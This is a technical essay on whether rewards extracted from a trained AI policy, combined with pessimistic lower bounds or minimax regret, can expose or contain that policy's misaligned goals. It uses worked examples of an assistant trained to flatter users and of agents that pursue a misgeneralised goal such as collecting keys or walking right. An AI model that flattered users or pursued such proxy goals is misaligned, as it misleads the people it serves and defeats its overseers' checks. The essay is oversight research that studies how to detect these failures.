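# Can pessimism about a reward extracted from a policy catch that policy's misaligned goals?

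## Rewards computed from a policy, and what it means to be pessimistic about them

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer goals from behaviour. A researcher records what a system does and then computes a reward function, a rule that scores actions or outcomes, under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. Roboticists have long applied these methods to human demonstrations. More recently, a few researchers have applied them to trained AI systems, whose goals are not written down anywhere. A reward computed this way might reveal that a system has bad goals, or at least help limit the damage. The usual way to limit damage from a doubtful reward is pessimism, which means acting on a cautious lower estimate of the reward instead of the best guess. Whether pessimism helps is much less clear when the reward comes from the system under suspicion.

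### An assistant and its rewards

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. The assistant has only three possible responses. It can say to throw the rice away, say that the rice will be fine if reheated well, or decline to advise. The first is right, since some bacteria in rice leave toxins that survive reheating. The assistant's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each response to each question. In practice, that rule is a large neural network.

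The designers want correct and useful answers. A reward function that expressed exactly what they want would be the *intended reward*, but nobody has it. They usually have a *reward model* instead, a second network that scores responses. They train it by showing people pairs of responses and fitting the scores to people's choices, and then they adjust the policy so that its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant before this adjustment can serve as a *reference policy* to compare the adjusted one against.

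A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy scores higher on average. Good behaviour in training doesn't show which reward a policy is good at earning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy game that rewarded opening boxes, where each box needed one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. At test time there were more keys than boxes, and the policy kept competently collecting more keys than it could use. A trained policy whose goals are in doubt in this way is a *suspect policy*.

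Some systems estimate reward in a separate component. One example from Ngo and colleagues is PlaNet, a 2018 planning system with separate learned models of the current state, what follows each action, and reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted reward for each. An engineer who distrusts the reward model can lower its output before the planner uses it.

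Penalizing unfamiliar outputs also works on language models when a reward model picks the final answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model produce up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, because a larger pool held more odd responses that the reward model overrated. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score in proportion to how unfamiliar the response was, accuracy at 512 answers rose to 81.1%.

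An end-to-end policy has no separate part that computes a reward. One network maps the question to the answer, and any goals it has are implicit in its weights and activations. Being pessimistic about a reward means lowering its score, so anyone who wants to do this must first compute a reward from the policy.

### Reading a reward off the probabilities

For systems that give a single response to each prompt there is a simple formula, and it comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the reference policy. In the adjustment step designers look for the policy that maximises

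$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term penalises departure from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

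This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this rearrangement. To train with less compute, they substituted the right-hand side for the reward in the usual model of human preferences, which let them fit the policy directly to people's choices without a separate reward model. In their words, "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". The same formula can also be used to compute a reward from a finished policy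 and a reference policy. An *extracted reward* is a reward computed in this way, from a policy's own behaviour or probabilities, such that the policy is optimal for it.

Here is the rice question with invented numbers, taking $\beta = 1$ and leaving out the constant.

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| Reheat it, it will be fine | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
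| Decline to advise | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The wrong answer gets the highest reward because training tripled its probability. The trained policy is optimal in the sense that it makes the best trade-off between this reward and staying near the reference. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference, the best policy for the same reward would recommend reheating every time.

The missing constant, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for every response to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same question about rice. The formula's scores for different prompts, such as one about rice and one about tax, have different, unknown baselines, so we can't compare them directly.

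The calculation does not require a policy trained by direct preference optimisation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference in log-probability between two language models as a relative reward and uses it to compare the Llama and Gemma models. For a long response, the extracted reward is the sum of these differences over the response's tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time (*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, 2025). Because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* weights each token's log-ratio by the average of its two probabilities, which reduces the influence of the many tokens that neither model is likely to produce.

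### Many rewards fit one policy

The formula delivers a definite answer because it assumes a particular penalty and a particular reference. Drop those assumptions and the answer stops being unique. The *feasible set* is the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal in a given environment. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, write it as

$$\{\, r : J^{\pi}(r) = J^{*}(r) \,\},$$

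where $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$, and $J^{*}(r)$ is the most that any policy could earn. Infinitely many rewards belong to this set, however much behaviour the observer records. A reward of zero for everything always belongs, since every policy is optimal when nothing matters. In the game with the keys, a reward for opening boxes and a reward for holding keys call for much the same conduct as long as keys are scarce, so training behaviour could hardly tell them apart.

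The gap $J^{*}(r) - J^{\pi}(r)$ is the policy's *regret* under $r$, meaning how much less reward it earns than the best available policy. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate it with a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and picks the muffin. A reward that gives the cake 1 falls outside the feasible set whether it gives the muffin 0.99 or 0. The regret is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the first reward describes the person's tastes far better. A policy's regret is zero by definition under any reward in its feasible set.

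### Pessimism, step by step

Pessimism about rewards entered AI safety as a way to guard against designers' oversights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. Her reward doesn't mention lava because there was none in her test environment. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It counts all rewards that would have produced the same behaviour in the test environment as equally likely, including some that penalise lava heavily. A robot that plans cautiously over all of these rewards therefore avoids lava.

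The procedure starts from an estimate of the reward. Around the estimate it puts a set $U$ of rewards that the evidence doesn't rule out, or a probability distribution over them. It then judges each policy by the worst reward in the set and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in U}\; J^{\pi}(r).$$

Taken literally, pessimism can be paralysing. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They inferred a distribution over rewards from demonstrations and optimised the average outcome together with the average over the bad tail of the distribution, using adjustable weights.

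Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put a similar dial into a single formula. Let $p$ be the current belief about the reward of one response. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ for the change. The cautious reward is what remains when the adversary has done its worst:

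$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) \right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If the belief is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation on the right equals $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and the expression collapses to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The cautious reward is the best guess minus an amount proportional to the uncertainty. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty stops the adversary from moving, and the cautious reward is just the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the general expression falls to the lowest reward that the belief allows. This $\beta$ penalizes the adversary's moves and is distinct from the earlier $\beta$, which penalized departures from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but note that they could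 differ.

In the rice example, suppose a reward model gives "reheat it" a mean score of 2.0 with variance 3.0, because scorers fitted to different raters disagree about it, and gives "throw it away" a mean of 1.5 with variance 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the cautious scores are 0.5 and 1.25, which reverses the ranking and puts the good answer, "throw it away", first.

### Whose uncertainty?

The variance produced the whole effect in that example, and a variance has to come from data. Hahami and colleagues write that the cautious reward is "only as informative as the posterior" behind it, the posterior being the belief after seeing the data. They suggest getting the posterior from several reward models trained side by side, or from a reward model whose last layer carries a probability distribution. Both methods rely on judgements about which responses are better. In the lava case the evidence came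 from a human designer, and Brown and colleagues relied on an expert whose demonstrations they had reason to trust.

Pessimism about extracted rewards can still be based on human data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of a set of human preferences, extract a reward from each, and act on the lowest reward. Where the policies disagree, the human preferences provided little evidence.

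The penalty used by Yu and colleagues is a mixed case. The scores come from a reward model trained on outside data, but the penalty measures unfamiliarity against the language model's own typical responses, which requires no labels. That is enough to catch very unusual answers, but a wrong answer that the policy gives habitually would look familiar and receive little penalty.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a working version of pessimism about a suspect policy, but its uncertainty comes almost wholly from that policy. The researchers trained a language model to be less toxic, then collected a completion from it and one from its baseline model for each prompt. They treated the trained model's completion as the preferred one in every pair and inferred a distribution over the weights of a simple reward function that would explain these "preferences".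 The spread of this distribution shows how many different rewards still fit, and they used it to flag prompts on which the inferred goal is unreliable. When they trained a fresh model on the inferred reward, they used the mean of the distribution, with no lower bound, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. This is good evidence that the method can recover a goal. But this $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty about what the trained model favours, so it shrinks with more samples from the model, whatever the model favours.

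Doubt about what people want has to come from elsewhere. An *external anchor* is information about what people want, or about the system's actual goal, that was not computed from the suspect policy's behaviour. One kind is *held-out human labels*, which are human judgements of responses that played no part in training the policy or extracting its reward.

### The proposal and the objection

The proposal is to compute a reward from the suspect policy, put an uncertainty set around it, and let the system act only on the lower bound. Where the extracted reward is uncertain, the bound will be low, and the system will hold back or ask for help. This would give end-to-end policies the protection that a planner with an explicit reward model can already have.

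The objection is that an extracted reward only restates what the policy already does. *IR$^3$* (2026) describes the reward from direct preference optimisation as "tightly coupled to the policy's own log-probabilities". AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats an older, more general version of the point, in which a creature twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does. On this view, if the policy's goals are wrong, the extracted reward is wrong in the same way, and a lower bound on it provides no standard for measuring the error.

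## Why a lower bound on the extracted reward gives back almost the same policy

If a planner optimizes the extracted reward without adjusting it, the objection holds exactly, because the best policy for that reward is the one it came from. If the planner first subtracts a margin for uncertainty, it gets almost the same policy. A planner that guards against every reward in the feasible set, instead of using the single estimate, does no better. Each claim has a short proof, which assumes that the environment is the one in which the researcher extracted the reward.

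One example will serve for all of them. People show an assistant a draft of their work and ask for an opinion. It can give an honest assessment, a flattering one or a vague one. The designers want honesty, but training has nearly doubled the flattery. With $\beta = 1$ and the unknown constant left out, the extraction formula gives these rewards:

| Response | Reference policy $\pi_0$ | Trained policy $\pi$ | Extracted reward |
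|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Flattering | 0.40 | 0.79 | +0.68 |
| Vague | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

### Planning on the extracted reward

Write $\hat r$ for the extracted reward and $q$ for any policy that the planner might choose. The planner wants the $q$ with the highest average reward after the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. Since $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and the KL divergence is itself an average of logarithms, the reference policy appears in both terms and cancels:

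$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - \log\frac{q}{\pi_0}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So the planner's only optimal choice is $q = \pi$.

In the example, the trained policy has an average reward of 0.33 and a penalty of 0.33, so its score is zero. The reference policy has no penalty, but its average reward is −0.42. A policy that was honest 90% of the time, flattering 5% and vague 5% would score −1.30. Alternatives score worse the more they differ from the flattering policy, and being honest doesn't raise their score.

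This is a special case of an identity that *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves for any reward: the amount by which a policy misses the best penalised score is proportional to its KL divergence from the best policy. An engineer can learn something from that divergence when the reward is independent, because the best policy could then be any policy, but when the reward is extracted from the suspect policy, the best policy is always the suspect policy itself.

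The cancellation does require the planner to use the same $\beta$ as the extraction. If the planner uses a different penalty weight $\beta'$, the best policy becomes

$$q(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}.$$

Halving the penalty in the example raises flattery from 79% to 95%, and doubling it lowers flattery to 62%. Flattery falls only because a heavier penalty pulls every probability back towards the reference policy. If training had made the assistant more honest, a heavier penalty would undo part of that improvement.

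### The penalty is already a kind of pessimism

One might hope that the planner above is simply not cautious enough. In fact, the KL penalty already makes it cautious. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that maximising a reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary opponent who tampers with the reward. The planner picks a policy, and the opponent subtracts an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response, subject to a budget:

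$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The opponent can subtract more from one response's reward only by subtracting less from another's, or even adding to it. Against a policy $\pi$, the most damaging amount to subtract is $\Delta(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, which is exactly the reward that the extraction formula gives for $\pi$.

If the planner starts from the extracted reward, the opponent subtracts −0.92 from honesty, 0.68 from flattery and −2.30 from vagueness, which leaves all three at zero and the planner indifferent between them. Brekelmans and colleagues use this indifference to test whether a policy is optimal. They trained policies in a small grid world where the reward was 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping in water, then checked that the tampered rewards, counting future reward, were equal across actions. The test is informative there because the researchers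 wrote the reward themselves, but a reward extracted from the policy passes it automatically, even if the policy is terrible.

The game guarantees that the policy earns at least its penalised score, which is zero here, under any reward the opponent could produce within the budget. But if the intended reward is 1 for honesty, −1 for flattery and 0 for vagueness, the trained policy averages −0.59. The guarantee doesn't cover this reward, because turning the extracted reward into it would take the opponent's sum to 2.23, over the budget of 1.

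Adding 1 to all three intended rewards lowers the sum to 0.82, which is within budget, but doesn't change what the designers want. The guarantee therefore offers little reassurance, because it concerns the level of reward, which the extraction formula doesn't determine.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

The proposal asks for more caution than this, in the form of an explicit lower bound. Suppose the true value of response $y$ may lie anywhere within $w(y)$ of the extracted reward. A planner who fears the worst assumes $\hat r(y) - w(y)$ for every response, since no other value in the range is lower. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

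$$q(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(\hat r(y) - w(y))/\beta} = \pi(y)\,e^{-w(y)/\beta}.$$

The pessimistic policy is the suspect policy with a discount on each response, and everything depends on how the discounts differ.

If $w$ is the same for every response, the discounts cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, and the result is $\pi$ again. The margin can also vary from prompt to prompt, because adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses this fact. So if an engineer thought the extracted reward was very unreliable on medical questions and set a large margin for all of them, the policy would still give the same medical answers.

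The most obvious reason for a margin to vary between responses is sampling error. A researcher who can only watch the assistant estimates its probabilities by counting, and counts of rare responses are less reliable. A common choice of margin is $w = 1/\sqrt{\text{count}}$. In 1,000 samples from the trained policy, we would expect about 200 honest responses, 790 flattering ones and 10 vague ones, so the margins are 0.07, 0.04 and 0.32. The table shows the resulting policy and the results for smaller and larger samples.

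| Response | Trained policy | Pessimistic, 100 samples | Pessimistic, 1,000 samples | Pessimistic, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| Flattering | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.797 | 0.791 |
| Vague | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Pessimism makes the assistant slightly more flattering. This effect shrinks as the sample grows, until the planner returns the trained policy itself. A researcher who can read a language model's probabilities directly has no sampling error, so the margin is zero and the planner simply returns the trained policy.

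The change goes in the same direction whenever the margin shrinks as a response becomes more common. The most common response then gets the smallest discount, so its share can't fall, and the ranking of responses by probability stays the same. Rare behaviour loses probability whether it is good or bad. If training had produced an assistant that was honest 79% of the time and flattering 20% of the time, the same procedure would have made it slightly more honest, but if honesty had been the 1% response, its share would have fallen by about a quarter.

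No response's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{(w_{\max} - w_{\min})/\beta}$, where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest margins. With 1,000 samples, that factor is 1.32. The variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived changes the policy even less. If the variance is about one over the count, the margins are half the variance, and flattery rises from 79.0% to 79.1%.

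The lower bound would rank honesty above flattery only if the margin on flattery exceeded the margin on honesty by more than $\log(0.79/0.20)$, or 1.37. Margins based on counts are instead larger for honesty. Someone could still set a large enough margin on flattery, for instance because human raters disagree strongly about whether flattering answers are good, but the improvement would then come from the raters, not from the extracted reward.

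### Asking for help instead

As a fallback, the proposal also had the system hold back or ask for help when the lower bound is low. If holding back is one of the policy's own responses, the count-based margin penalizes it. In the example, the vague response is the closest to holding back, and it gets the largest discount because it is the rarest.

Designers could instead add an "ask a human" option with a fixed reward $c$, and let the assistant give a response only if the lower bound on that response's reward is above $c$. With 1,000 samples, the lower bounds are −0.99 for honesty, 0.64 for flattery and −2.62 for vagueness. Any $c$ between −0.99 and 0.64 lets flattery through and refers honest assessments to a human. A higher $c$ refers everything to a human, and a lower one lets both flattery and honesty through. No threshold blocks flattery but allows honesty, because the policy already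 favours flattery and the lower bound keeps that order.

### When the same recipe works

None of this counts against pessimism in general. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) study a planner with the same KL penalty and a very similar margin in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. The planner learns from a fixed log of past actions and subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward. In the simplest setting, this penalty shrinks with the square root of how often the reference policy takes that action. They prove that the planner gets close to the best possible policy with relatively little data, as long as the log covers the actions the best policy would take.

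The crucial difference is that their log also records the reward each action earned. Suppose the reference assistant gives 1,000 responses and people rate them, with averages of 1 for honesty, −1 for flattery and 0 for vagueness. Using $1/\sqrt{\text{count}}$ for the margins and $\beta = 1$ as before, the pessimistic policy is honest 85% of the time, flattering 9% and vague 6%. The same formula gave 79.7% flattery before, and the only change is that the reward estimates now come from people's ratings instead of the policy.

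### The worst case over the feasible set

A more thorough pessimist would choose the policy that does best in the worst case over the whole feasible set, rather than trust the single estimate $\hat r$. This seems more promising because the set might include the intended reward.

But the definition of the set settles the matter. Take any collection $U$ of rewards from the set and any rival policy $q$. Under each reward in $U$, $\pi$ by definition earns the maximum $J^*(r)$ and $q$ earns at most that, so

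$$\min_{r \in U} J^{\pi}(r) = \min_{r \in U} J^{*}(r) \ge \min_{r \in U} J^{q}(r).$$

The suspect policy $\pi$ has zero regret under every reward in the collection, whatever it does, so no policy can have a lower worst-case regret. A milder rule, such as Brown and colleagues' mix of the average and the bad tail, doesn't help, because other policies can at most tie with $\pi$ under each of the rewards being averaged.

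The feasible set for an assistant that always flatters contains every reward that puts flattery at the top, alone or tied. One such reward gives flattery 1 and the other responses 0, so a consistently honest assistant has a regret of 1 under it. Multiplying that reward by a hundred gives another reward in the set, under which the honest assistant's regret is 100. Without a cap on the rewards, the worst-case regret of any departure from constant flattery is infinite.

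The assistant in the running example sometimes gives an honest response, sometimes a flattering one and sometimes a vague one. Without a KL penalty, this policy is optimal only if all three responses are equally good, because otherwise it could get more reward by dropping the worst one. So the feasible set contains only reward functions that give all three the same reward. Every policy has zero regret under these functions, and the set no longer shows even that the assistant prefers to flatter.

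Including the KL penalty restores that information. The feasible rewards are then the extracted reward plus any constant, and by the identity above, a rival policy $q$ has regret $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ under all of them. Constant flattery has a regret of 0.24 and constant honesty 1.61, so a pessimist who had to choose between these two would choose flattery.

### Allowing for mistakes

The proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the rewards under consideration. This is a strong assumption, and Lazzati and colleagues relax it by defining a second feasible set for an imperfect expert. This set contains the rewards under which the expert's regret lies between two known limits, $L$ and $U$. If $L$ is above zero, the planner knows that the policy is making mistakes, so a pessimistic planner might be expected to choose a different one.

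Minimising worst-case regret can return the original policy even when that policy is known to be suboptimal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assistant that always flatters is known to fall short of the best response by between 0.05 and 0.1. The possible rewards then include one that gives honesty 1, flattery 0.9 and vagueness 0, and another with the values for honesty and vagueness swapped. Moving a tenth of the probability from flattery to honesty lowers regret by 0.01 under the first reward but raises it by 0.09 under the second. Moving it to vagueness does the reverse. Splitting it between the two doesn't help either, because any move away from flattery raises the average regret over both rewards. Constant flattery therefore still has the smallest worst-case regret, and this holds whenever the upper limit on the shortfall is below one half.

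The planner has no information about which way to change the policy. If the designers added that vagueness is never the best response, honesty would have to be, and constant honesty would have zero regret. That one fact about what people want would help the planner more than any amount of caution.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, supplied direction another way, by combining several imperfect demonstrators. A person states an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. The researchers tested this in a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how much the truly best policy would lose under the recovered reward. The loss was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all twenty.

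A standard method, which fits the reward that makes the pooled behaviour most likely, barely improved over the same range, from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues explain that likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever occurs frequently, even when it is a mistake. A test with a small language model showed this. Five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools, but each knew only one of the five tools and made dummy calls for the others. The likelihood method's learned score ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 50% that a constant score would get. Kim and colleagues' own method averaged 70%.

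This shows that rewards inferred from flawed behaviour can be better than the behaviour. But the demonstrators made different mistakes, so each could expose errors in the others, and someone had to state how bad each demonstrator might be. With a single suspect policy, there are no others to compare it with. Several assistants trained on the same human feedback might not help much either, since they would probably all have learned to flatter.

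### The average of the feasible rewards

Even if the worst case is uninformative, the middle of the feasible set might be useful, and a planner would need a central estimate from which to set a lower bound. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) worked out this middle in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no average until someone limits it. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual limit, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others. In a small environment with two states and four deterministic policies, one policy is optimal for only a sixth of the permitted rewards when the planner is very patient, whereas an even split would give it a quarter. Anyone who averages over these rewards is therefore unintentionally assuming that some behaviours are likelier than others. Lazzati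 and Metelli instead limit how valuable any state can be and how far any action can fall short of the best one, which gives each policy an equal share.

The average then has a simple form, and it is easy to see why. Any reward for which the expert is optimal can be written as

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - D(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, $p$ is the probability of moving to each next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. $D(s,a)$ is the shortfall of action $a$, which is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for the others. The permitted values of $V$ are spread evenly around zero, so they average to zero. This leaves only the shortfall, which averages zero for the expert's action and some fixed amount for every other action.

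The exact result depends on how the researcher assumes that the expert's behaviour relates to its reward. The paper has a theorem for each of three common assumptions, and each holds up to rescaling, meaning multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant:

- **The expert always takes a best action (Theorem 4.6).** The policy must be deterministic. In states that the expert visits, the average reward is 1 for its action and 0 for any other. In states that it never visits, every action gets $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of actions.
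- **The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\lambda$ (Theorem 4.7).** The average reward is $\log \pi(a|s)$. The expert must visit every state and give every action at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$, and the limit on shortfalls must be at least $\lambda \log(1/\pi_{\min})$.
- **The expert picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the best total reward obtainable after the action (Theorem 4.8).** The average reward is $\log \pi(a|s)$ minus the logarithm of the expert's most likely action's probability. The conditions on visits and probabilities are the same, and the stated limit on shortfalls is at least $\tau \log(1/(k\pi_{\min}))$.

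That last limit seems slightly too small. With $\tau = 1$ it is 3.51 for the flattering assistant, but by the paper's formula the vague response falls short by 4.37, so the limit must be at least 4.37 for the average to exist.

For the flattering assistant, the average reward under Theorem 4.7 is −1.61 for honesty, −0.24 for flattery and −4.61 for vagueness. Under Theorem 4.8, the values are −1.37, 0 and −4.37. If the assistant always flattered, Theorem 4.6 would give 0, 1 and 0. In each case, the average reward can be computed from the assistant's behavior alone, without the transition probabilities $p$, so two assistants that behaved identically in the same situations would get the same average reward even if their actions had completely different consequences.

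Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, in the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward is optimal for the expert's true reward too, provided that the assumption about the expert's behaviour is right. This is reassuring when the expert is trusted, but when the expert is a suspect policy, the "true reward" is the suspect's own goal, and the new policy is optimal for that goal. When they planned on the average reward in an unchanged grid world, they got what they call a "more aggressive" version of the expert, which pursued the same objective without the randomness, much as the assistant would if it flattered every time.

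### A grid world with reversed arrows

The paper also tests what happens when the effects of actions change. In a 10×10 grid, the expert could move left, right, up or down, or stay put. In a second grid, the four moves were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right, while staying put worked as before. One expert moved right for a few steps in the first grid and then stopped. Another chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities. The researchers computed the average reward from the behaviour in the first grid and used it to plan in the second.

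For comparison, they computed a mimic, the policy whose pattern of visited cells and pressed buttons in the second grid comes as close as possible to the expert's pattern in the first. The mimic was quite similar to the planner's policy. Both largely tried to replay the expert's button presses in the cells where it had made them, even though the arrows now led the opposite way. The main difference was that the mimic gave the most weight to the cells where the expert had spent the most time, whereas the planner weighted all visited cells equally.

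The environments are tiny, and the experiments assumed complete knowledge of the expert's policy in every cell it visited. But the result fits the theorems, since a reward for repeating actions should produce repetition. The penalty on unfamiliar behaviour also appears in another form. In the runs with random experts, every action in an unvisited cell got the lowest possible reward, about −14, so a planner that started somewhere unfamiliar headed back to cells the expert had visited.

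The agent had to plan its route there because the arrows were reversed. When forbidden cells blocked the way, a planner that valued the future highly went around them, and one that valued it less went to familiar cells nearby instead, though the expert had demonstrated neither route.

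## What the extracted reward adds when the situation changes

The proofs so far assume that the environment stays the same. The suspect policy has zero regret there under every reward in the feasible set, but those rewards can have different optimal policies in a new environment. A planner that guards against all of them may then depart from the suspect policy, and it may find that no choice is safe. This is the best reply to the objection, but it works for some kinds of bad goal and fails completely for others.

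### The coin moves

In a hypothetical video game, a character starts in the middle of a corridor and can walk to either end. In every training level, a coin was at the right end, and the trained policy always walks right. In a new level, the coin is at the left end.

Two rewards fit the training record equally well. One gives 1 for reaching the right end, and the other gives 1 for getting the coin. Both are in the feasible set, but in the new level the agent would have to move in opposite directions to earn them.

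| Choice in the new level | Regret if the reward is for the right end | Regret if the reward is for the coin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pick a direction at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the training levels, walking right has a worst-case regret of 0. In the new level, the lowest worst-case regret the planner can achieve is 0.5. That rise is a warning, which the planner computed from the policy's old behaviour and a description of the new level, without human labels.

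Walking in a random direction is a poor way to respond to a warning. Suppose the character can also wait for a person to point the right way, and that waiting lowers either reward by 0.2. Waiting then has the lowest worst-case regret in the new level, so the planner waits. In a training level it would walk right, because that has no regret. The system then behaves as intended, asking for help when its possible goals call for different actions and otherwise carrying on with the task.

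### The minimax-regret rule

Write $F$ for the feasible set computed from the training environment and $B$ for a set that limits how large rewards can be. The rule chooses

$$\pi_W \in \arg\min_{\pi'} \max_{r \in F \cap B} \left[ J^{*}_{\text{new}}(r) - J^{\pi'}_{\text{new}}(r) \right],$$

where the subscript means that both averages refer to the new environment. For each candidate policy, the planner finds the reward under which that policy has the most regret. It then picks the policy for which this figure is smallest.

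Lazzati and Metelli contrast this "worst-case" method with their average reward. They had proposed the worst-case method shortly before. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) applies it to several tasks, including planning in changed dynamics. They call the worst-case loss that remains after the best choice the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. In the coin game, this uninformativeness is 0 in the old levels and 0.5 in the new one.

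The idea is much older. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) used minimax regret to plan when a user has specified a reward only roughly, and noted that the limits on the reward could also come from observed behaviour. They credit minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to worst-case reward because worst-case reward leads to overly conservative policies. Regret penalises a policy only where some other policy would have done better under the same reward. Every feasible set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, so if rewards can't be negative, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero and the planner can't rank them. The zero reward doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice, because every policy has zero regret under it.

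Regret also measures how much a difference between possible rewards matters. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, one possible reward gives action A 1 and action B 0, while the other gives A slightly less than 1 and B 1. If "slightly less" means 0.9, always choosing A has a worst-case regret of only 0.1, even though B is the better action under the second reward. Lazzati and Metelli recommend an even mix of A and B as better still, but this looks like a slip, because an even mix has a regret of 0.5 under the first reward. The best mix chooses B one time in eleven and has a worst-case regret of about 0.09.

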